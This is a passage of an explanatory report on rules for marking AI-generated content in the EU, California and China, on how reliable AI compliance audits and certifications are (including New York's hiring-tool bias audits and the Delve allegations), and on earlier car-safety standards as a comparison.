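| Length in tokens | Green tokens in unmarked text | Green tokens in marked text | Score of marked text | Chance that an unmarked text has as many |
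|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The watermark is equally strong in every row, but chance affects short texts much more. A platform that flagged every 20-token comment with 13 or more green tokens would wrongly flag about 130,000 of every million such comments written by people.

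Editing weakens the signal too. If someone rewrites the text until only 57.5% of the tokens are green, the detector needs about four times as much text to reach the same score. Predictable text is also hard to mark. A model completing "The capital of France is" has only one sensible next word, and software code has many such passages.

### Fingerprint databases

A company can record what its generator produces instead of changing the content. For pictures and sound, it stores a fingerprint, the approximate number that C2PA also uses to recover lost records. For text, it can log the words themselves. Anyone who wants to check a file submits it, and the company looks for a match.

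Fingerprint matching works on output that is hard to watermark, but the database has to include everything the generator has ever made, which is costly and raises privacy problems. Matching also becomes less reliable as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a genuine photograph checked against a billion stored fingerprints would produce one false match on average. Developers also never see the output of models that people download and run on their own computers, so they cannot add it to the database.

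### Three versions of the EU's marking code

Between November 2025 and June 2026, six independent academics, led by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, turned the four qualities in Article 50(2) of the AI Act (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable) into a code. The European Commission says the participants included AI providers, developers of marking tools, civil society groups and academics.

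*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) followed 187 written submissions. The submissions and expert advice mostly favoured combining several techniques, because no single technique has all four qualities. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) and the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) kept that principle but changed much else.

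| Technique | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally signed metadata | Required | Required, with a link to the detector | Required, but need only state that AI made or altered the content |
| Invisible watermark | Required | Required, except for very short text | Required, except for text under 200 tokens |
| Second watermark that anyone can read | Not required | Required for audio, images and video | One of several options for interoperability |
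| Fingerprints or logs | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Watermark built into downloadable models | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Detectors that work without a mark | Required from model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Signed certificate for text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |

Most of these changes made the code easier to comply with. The chairs explained in the second draft that they had made anything beyond the Act's requirements voluntary, and the European Commission said the new version reduced the compliance burden. The chairs did not say in their introduction to either draft who asked for which change, so the influence of particular companies is harder to trace than it was with the code for general-purpose models.

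Some of the deletions also had good technical reasons. The first draft would have required developers of downloadable models to build a watermark into the model itself, but the security of such watermarks was described in the draft's own glossary as "inherently limited" because the key comes with the model. Anyone who downloads the model can look for the key. According to the final text, detectors that look for traces of AI without relying on a mark were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

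Another deletion affected the companies that sell marking tools. In the second draft, a provider could rely on an outside firm's tool only if that firm had signed the code and shown the authorities that its tool complied. This would have given signatory vendors a protected market. In the final version, a provider may use any vendor but stays responsible for the result, and vendors can still sign voluntarily.

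### What the final code requires

Pictures, sound files, videos and formatted documents need two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. One mark is also enough for a generator built into a physical product that prevents the output from leaving it. A provider may use a different technique, or a single one, if it can show that the alternative performs at least as well.

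The code does not name a format for the signed metadata. IPTC (2026), the news-industry body that keeps a list of verified publishers, concludes that only C2PA meets the code's description. If authorities agree, C2PA's steering committee controls in practice what this part of the code requires, although nobody in the EU appointed it to that role.

Each provider also has to offer a free detector. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups must always have free access. The detector must report which kind of mark it found and delete uploads. When their systems transform a file, signatories must keep its existing metadata as far as feasible. They must also forbid users to remove metadata deliberately.

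Providers have to test their marking before release, but there are no common benchmarks yet. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), providers use their own until there are. The code lists the kinds of damage to test against, including cropping, compression, paraphrasing, and photographing a screen, but doesn't specify how many marks should survive.

A separate part covers deployers, who must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for. They can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI" or an equivalent. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields, people in tests noticed and understood the icon much better when it included a word such as "modified".

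### Who signed, and when the duty began

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, 103 of them the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' part, as did several firms that sell marking or detection tools. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

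Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. The marking code is probably easier for Meta to accept, since the company sits on C2PA's steering committee and already has influence over the likely metadata format. Garina adds that the possible fines, which are as high as those for general-purpose models, make signing attractive.

New generators had to mark their output from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which Freshfields described when lawmakers agreed on it, gave older generators until 2 December. By early December, the older systems, which include most of the popular ones, had been under the duty for only a few days.

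The same European Union law changed who checks the marks. Its preamble says that, with some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems when the same company or group also made the general-purpose model they are built on. So the AI Office would normally check the watermark in an image generator that a large laboratory builds on its own model. A start-up that builds on another company's model answers to a national authority, which might judge the same watermark differently.

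### Why the four qualities conflict

In the final code, the four words have these meanings:

- **Effective:** people can get a detection result and understand it.
- **Reliable:** the detector correctly tells the provider's output from other content.
- **Robust:** detection still works after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems.

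Robustness and reliability conflict because both depend on the detector's threshold. Suppose a provider flags text that scores 4 or more. At 200 tokens, with the invented watermark above, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 40,000 human texts but miss about four in ten marked ones, even before anyone edits them. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch edited copies, it wrongly flags more human texts. It could instead push the model harder towards green tokens, but the writing would get worse.

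The final code leaves this balance to the provider. Both drafts called for separate rates of false alarms and missed marks. The final text asks for "relevant metrics", such as an error rate, which its glossary defines as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. The provider in the example could therefore report its false alarm rate of 1 in 40,000 and leave out the four in ten marks it misses.

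For text, effectiveness and reliability conflict. The public should be able to check content, but a detector that often misjudges short passages can do harm, for example when a teacher uses it on the work of a pupil suspected of cheating. The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves. Under that restriction, a fact-checker could test a suspicious letter but its recipient could not.

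Making watermarks interoperable can make them less robust, because robustness depends partly on secrecy. If a website can read every company's watermark, an attacker can use the site to test small changes to a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Someone could also copy an openly readable watermark onto a genuine photograph of a flood to make the flood look invented. The second draft acknowledged that its public watermark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempted it from the requirement to resist attacks.

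The final code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common query system, place a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or find something comparable. Until then, someone who finds a picture without metadata may have to try each company's detector in turn.

Combining signed metadata with a watermark eases the conflicts because the code judges the two marks together. The metadata is reliable and anyone with the right software can read it, while the watermark is harder to remove. But once a platform strips the metadata, only the watermark remains, and nothing offsets its weaknesses.

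### California: the statute lists the data

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of September 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, which is the hardest to detect as AI-generated.

Each file must contain a hidden disclosure, which the law calls "latent". As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date when the system made or altered the content, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It must be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and, to the extent technically feasible, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider must also offer users a visible label and run a free public detection tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link. A company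 that licenses its generator to others must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the disclosures. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the start of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. It also extended the act to companies that do not make AI generators. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications and show users what it contains. To the extent technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip that data. New cameras and phones made for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must give users the option to record provenance data in what they capture.

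California's platform rule directly addresses the loss of records that weakens Content Credentials, while the EU's code only encourages platforms that sign it to preserve metadata. But California's rule protects only data in a format that an established standards body has adopted, so it depends heavily on industry agreeing on one. C2PA's case would be stronger if ISO adopted its specification.

### China: the standard sets the label

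China's internet regulator and three other agencies published rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 supplies the technical details, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. Mandatory Chinese national standards have the prefix "GB", while recommended ones have "GB/T".

The visible label must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. On a picture, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, so a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel picture needs characters at least 50 pixels high. On a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds. Audio needs a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The EU's code also lets deployers use a sound signal, but it doesn't specify one, and deployers must help the public understand the signal they use.

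The hidden label is a metadata field called "AIGC". It records whether AI made the content, who produced and distributed it, and an identifier from each. Companies may use two reserved entries to protect the label against tampering. Platforms must check this field. They label a post as AI-generated if the field marks it that way, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI generation. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

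An inspector can check most of this with a ruler and a metadata reader, and two inspectors will nearly always agree. The tradeoff is that the standard mostly governs the label when the content is created. A screenshot loses the metadata, and cropping can remove the visible label. A user can also ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

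### Which approach gives engineers the most guidance?

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the voluntary code | Listed information, in any suitable technique | Metadata with fixed fields |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | If the user wants one | Generally required, with a minimum size |
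| Text | From 200 tokens | Not covered | Covered |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep metadata | Must show it and not strip it, from 2027 | Must check it and label posts |

An engineer could build most of the Chinese label from the standard alone. California's law specifies what information to include but leaves the format to industry. The EU's law on its own leaves the most undecided. The EU's code specifies which techniques to use, but providers still decide how much editing a mark must survive and how many errors are acceptable. China avoided those decisions by regulating the label's form and not its durability.

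The approaches also differ in how easily the rules can keep up with the technology. C2PA can revise its format several times a year. California's law refers to industry standards, so practice can change as they do, but only the legislature can change the list of required information. The EU's chairs took about seven months to write their code, and its 200-token limit will probably fall as methods improve. In the meantime, a provider with a better technique can use it if it proves its case to the authorities. China's agencies took about half a year to go from public draft to final standard, but a company that invents a better label must still use the official one until the agencies revise the standard.

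### What tests of labelling have found

In early tests, most AI-generated content reached people without a usable label. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that large social platforms had labelled only about 30% of more than 500 AI-generated test posts. The same month, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credentials record to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin, in the video's description.

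All three tests took place before the EU and California duties began, so they measure voluntary practice. The *Washington Post* used a single video, which is not enough to rank the platforms. But the tests point to two failures: some generators add no mark, and some platforms ignore the marks they receive. The EU's marking duty addresses the first, so a provider could comply fully and its pictures could still appear without a label on a platform that doesn't check for marks.

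## What do audits and compliance software prove?

A company that has to convince a regulator, a customer or an insurer often buys its evidence from a compliance vendor. It may get a certificate, a bias audit to publish or a web page listing the checks it has passed. How much this proves depends on what the vendor examined and who chose and paid the vendor. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so researchers have been able to check the audits employers bought there.

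### What vendors sell

| Product | What the vendor does | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment | Compares the client's practices with a law or standard | A list of what is missing |
| Compliance software | Collects records from the client's systems and matches them to requirements | A dashboard and a file of evidence for an auditor |
| Bias audit | Calculates how a tool's results differ between groups | A report, which the law may require the client to publish |
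| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Examines how the client manages its AI work | A certificate, normally valid for three years |
| AIUC-1 certification | Examines and tests an AI agent against a private standard | A certificate linked to insurance |

BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells standards, training, certification and tests of AI models. In July 2026 three of its staff gave potential clients an online presentation, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). They recommended that firms start with a gap assessment, then list all their AI systems and the risk level of each, and then build checks into their engineers' routine.

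According to one slide, any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need a third-party assessment. This is wrong, because most providers may do their own assessments and the AI Act does not require deployers to get a third-party one. A firm that believed the slide could pay for a service it didn't need.

Most of the regulatory requirements that define quality in EN 18286 don't apply to firms whose AI is not high-risk. The presenters judged that an auditor could fully assess only about 47% of the clauses at such a firm, and warned that the certified "quality" would come close to "an empty statement".

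### Who checks the certifier?

ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't certify anyone. A company hires a certifier such as BSI. The certifier can apply for accreditation from a body such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, which checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. In 2025 ISO and IEC published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers of AI management systems. Accreditation is optional, so a customer should check a certificate for the accreditation body's mark.

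The client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. A hospital that relies on a supplier's certificate has no say in who issued it. A certifier that fails many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. The accreditation body limits leniency by reviewing files, watching some audits and suspending certifiers that break the rules, but it sees only a sample of the work.

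The certifier audits in two stages, first reading the client's policies and plans, then interviewing staff and sampling records to see whether the client does what it has written down. It returns at least once a year until the certificate expires. The general rules for certifiers forbid them to design a management system and then certify it, so a certifier may point out a gap but should not tell the client how to fill it.

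Each certificate has a scope, which might be one office or one product line. The standard also lists 38 controls, such as a process for assessing an AI system's impact on people, and the client can leave some out if it justifies the omission.

Provider B, the invented seller of hiring software, set its limit for wrongly rejecting qualified applicants at 10%, but its tool wrongly rejected 12% of qualified applicants aged 50 or older. B could still hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier would check that B had assessed the tool's impact, made someone responsible and kept the test results. It would not normally repeat the test or decide whether 12% was acceptable, and the certificate would not show the figure.

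The certificate is still useful evidence that someone at B has the job of looking for problems, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Standards tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. When a firm seeks certification, an outside auditor examines its controls, and testers repeatedly try to make its agent fail. The certificate helps the firm buy insurance against losses the agent causes.

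Insurance can give the people who write a standard a reason to be strict. Suppose a policy costs $15,000 a year and pays $1 million per incident. If certified agents have a 1% yearly chance of an incident, the insurer expects to pay out $10,000 a year on each and make a $5,000 profit. If the test also passes agents with a 5% chance, the insurer expects to pay out $50,000 a year on each of those and lose $35,000. A certifier paid a fixed fee doesn't bear that loss.

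The incentive is weaker if the firm that writes the standard only arranges the policies and other insurers pay the claims. It also works only for harms that lead to claims. A customer who loses money because an agent issued the wrong refund will complain, but a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring tool rarely learns why. Insurers also have no claims history on which to base a price for rare disasters.

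### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

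The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool puts forward 200 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though such a ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

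The ratio doesn't show how reliable the comparison is. With 100 men and 100 women, selections of 20 and 15 would also give 0.75, but a gap that large would appear by chance about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, it would appear by chance less than once in 200 times.

The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications, so it can't reveal wrongful rejections. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a New York audit would not show Provider B's 12% error rate for older applicants.

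For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above it, the ratio is 1. But suppose the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men. The selection rates are then 7% for men and 3% for women, a ratio of 0.43 that the published audit would not show.

### What employers published

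For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, looking for audits as a job seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people. An employer that weighs a CV scorer's output equally with an interview does not need an audit, even if another employer using the same scorer does. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. Wright and colleagues call the result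 "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below four-fifths (0.8). Employers had a reason not to publish worse ones. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant to sue, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a year. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. The 386 ratios probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

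The students' sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), tried to find every audit. It collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

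The quality of the audits varied:

- **Invented data.** About 16% of the reports used test data in place of records of real applicants. At least one auditor had made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores come out nearly equal for every group, whatever the tool does.
- **Other employers' data.** The law lets employers pool their records, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue seemed to share some of the same results.
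- **Impossible ratios.** In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. That cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require.
- **Missing applicants.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the ratios.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women whom it rejected, the women's selection rate would be 180 ÷ 1,200 = 15% and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled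 the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some vendors made strong claims from this evidence. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor graded tools as having "passed", but the researchers could find no failing grade that it had published.

### What the city checked

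The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. City staff had looked at 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, but 75% of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

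The city had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. So it had checked only employers that had published something. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

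Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have that power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix complaint handling, track whether audits are renewed each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection,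 including all those with unexplained duplicate results.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools, but the initiatives it describes mostly concern prices and subscriptions. With more resources, the department could check the audits properly, but it would still have no required ratio to enforce.

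### Compliance software and the Delve allegations

Most compliance software grew out of information security. Business customers often ask a supplier for an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how the supplier manages security, or a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on how it protects data. A "Type II" SOC 2 report covers how well the protections worked over several months.

Compliance software connects to the client's cloud accounts, staff records and code store. It checks, for instance, that every administrator logs in with a second factor. It maps that check to each standard that requires it, so the client can use the same evidence for all of them. It also supplies template policies, warns of lapses and passes the evidence to an auditor. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, a profile for investors, estimates that the market leader, Vanta, had about $220 million in annual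 recurring revenue at its 2025 funding round, and expects AI governance to be its next big market.

Automated checking suits security better than AI. A program can establish whether a database is encrypted. For a hiring tool, it can establish that a bias report exists and is recently dated and signed, but those checks would also have passed the New York audit with the random scores.

In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused the start-up Delve of selling fake compliance. The Substack post, *Delve*, linked to a leaked spreadsheet and draft audit reports, and alleged that Delve hosted pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main accusations are that evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 was fabricated and that audit firms approved reports without proper checks.

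The leak is the best-documented part because readers could open the files. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, itself a vendor, reports that the leak included 494 SOC 2 reports and that drafts already contained auditors' conclusions and test results. It also reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Sacra describes 493 of the reports as nearly identical. Similar wording alone proves little, because reports on similar firms often share a template. A conclusion written before the auditor has done any testing is much more serious. But these remain allegations, and the author's anonymity makes motive harder to judge.

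Delve denied wrongdoing. It said that it sells automation software and that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, write and sign the compliance reports. It also said that it gives clients templates, as other platforms do, rather than invented evidence.

If that is right, a report's reliability depends on the auditor. According to Captain Compliance, Delve's packages cost as little as $6,000 to $15,000, which leaves little money for testing. An auditor who gets clients through a platform also has a reason to please the company that runs it. The client may not mind a weak audit, because it uses the report to win customers, who can't see how the auditor worked. IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences.

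### Legal credit for following a framework

Some American states reward firms that follow a recognised framework. They most often name the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. It is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself if it found the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Recognised frameworks probably include ISO/IEC 42001. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent, so an impact ratio of 0.75 alone would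 not establish a violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as written, went further. It required firms that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. It also offered a defence to a firm that found and fixed a violation while following one of them. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued over rewriting the law, so a firm should check the current text before relying on that defence.

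Since 2018, Ohio law has given a firm sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a framework such as NIST's or ISO 27001.

These defences differ from the EU's presumption of conformity. In Texas, the company has to prove that it followed the framework, and a court decides whether it did. Because NIST issues no certificate, a firm that wants proof will probably buy it from a vendor. The law therefore gives commercial value to reports like those Delve's clients bought, but sets no rules for who may write them.

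### Should evaluators need a licence?

New York's rules already require an independent auditor, who may not have helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. A stricter rule would have the city assign auditors and pay them from a fund that employers contribute to. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution monitoring that found fabricated data from regulated firms and their outside auditors.

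An independent auditor also needs access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can see the training data.

Gerchick and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, a public archive to which employers must submit every audit in a standard format. They found that employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier record. An archive would have made the duplicate results and impossible ratios easy to spot. It would not help identify an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it.

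Others want the state to license the evaluators. As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The state could then revoke the licence of an auditor that submitted random scores, and the auditor could lose its business. However, if certificates protect developers from lawsuits, they will look for the most lenient certifier, and the state has to be willing to close it down.

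The question reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would not require evaluators of AI models to hold a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A reasonable case against licences at this stage is that few organisations can test the most capable models, some of them are small non-profits, and a demanding application process might suit large accounting firms better than people with the right skills. But without licences, there needs to be some other check on the developer's choice of evaluator, such as a regulator that can reject the evaluator or repeat its tests.

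Having a public agency do the testing itself would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but New York's experience shows the risk of relying on public evaluators alone. The city's reviewers had no client to please and still missed at least 16 of the 17 potential problems. They needed technical help and a procedure they actually followed.

### The case for vendors

Vendors argue that they spread good practice to firms without their own experts. A ten-person company that sells a CV scorer can't hire a lawyer, a statistician and a security engineer, but it can afford software that prompts it to keep logs and test each new version. BSI says it trained more than 160,000 people in 2025 across all its subjects. Large clients also spread good practice by asking small suppliers for certificates.

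Some vendors are open about what their products miss. The audit firm Eticas built a tool that automates New York's bias tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Eticas staff Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), describes the tests' limits, including the data the law requires, the groups it covers and the metric. They wrote the paper partly to help other cities and states draft better laws.

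There is some direct evidence that working through a checklist improves a product. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to software that reads emotions from faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The catalogue is a long questionnaire about the system itself, unlike ISO/IEC 42001.

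At first, the researchers could not assess fairness because the data included too little information on people's race and age. They found better data, retrained the model and tested it again. Testing revealed inconsistent performance that a review of the documents alone could have missed. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The researchers covered only two of the catalogue's six subjects, in part for lack of time. They also rebuilt the system, graded it and declared it had passed, as a provider that assesses itself under the AI Act would. Their trial is good evidence that a detailed checklist helps a team that wants to find faults, but a vendor's checklist gives much less assurance when the team using it only wants the certificate.

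## What happened when earlier technology rules were filled in by private bodies?

Long before the AI Act, governments wrote rules that set outcomes for cars, houses, medical devices and online tracking, and left much of the detail to manufacturers, certifiers and trade bodies. The American rule on crash protection worked best. It set numerical limits that the government could test itself, although for years the test missed a danger to children.

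### Crash protection in the United States

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 covers protecting people inside a car during a crash. By 1990, a new car had to protect a dummy the size of an average man in each front seat in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a solid barrier, even with seat belts unfastened. Instruments in each dummy measured the effects on its head, chest and thighs, and each measurement had a legal limit.

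For the head, the limit was a score of 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

where *a(t)* is the acceleration of the dummy's head as a multiple of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end, in seconds, of the part of the crash that gives the highest score. That part can last at most 0.036 seconds. A steady acceleration of 50 times gravity for 0.036 seconds scores 636 and passes. At 65 times gravity, which is 30% higher, the score is 1,226 and the car fails.

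Congress required air bags in cars only after carmakers had tried the alternatives on the road. In July 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection between 1987 and 1990. They could choose air bags or belts that fastened themselves, according to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress*. Buyers preferred air bags, and carmakers began to fit them in all their models. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to require them in every passenger vehicle by September 1998, according to the Mercatus Center (1998), a free-market research institute.

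American carmakers certify their own cars, as most providers of high-risk AI will certify their own systems. But NHTSA also buys cars from dealers, has laboratories crash them, and can order a recall if a model fails.

Early air bags had to inflate with enough force to protect a man without a seat belt, and that force could kill a child or small adult sitting close to them. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people, but its investigators had also identified 31 crashes in which air bags had caused deaths, especially of children. The legal test could not reveal this danger because it used only dummies the size of an average man.

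In 1997 NHTSA changed the test, giving carmakers an easier way to pass with unbelted dummies so that they could fit less powerful air bags. Carmakers redesigned the bags in their 1998 and 1999 models. In *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane credits the older bags with saving thousands of people but confirms that they harmed people close to them. A rule issued in 2000 added dummies representing small women, children and babies, and all new passenger vehicles had to meet it by model year 2007.

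The agency could see both the benefit and the harm because it collects data on every fatal crash on American public roads. Kahane describes how it estimates a device's effect by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the device, then repeating the comparison later with newer cars. The estimates for seat belts and front air bags have stayed quite stable.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The federal standards account for only part of this total, because carmakers fitted some devices before the law required them and seat belts save only people who wear them. Even so, no comparable estimate exists for any of the other three rules.

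### New Zealand's leaking houses

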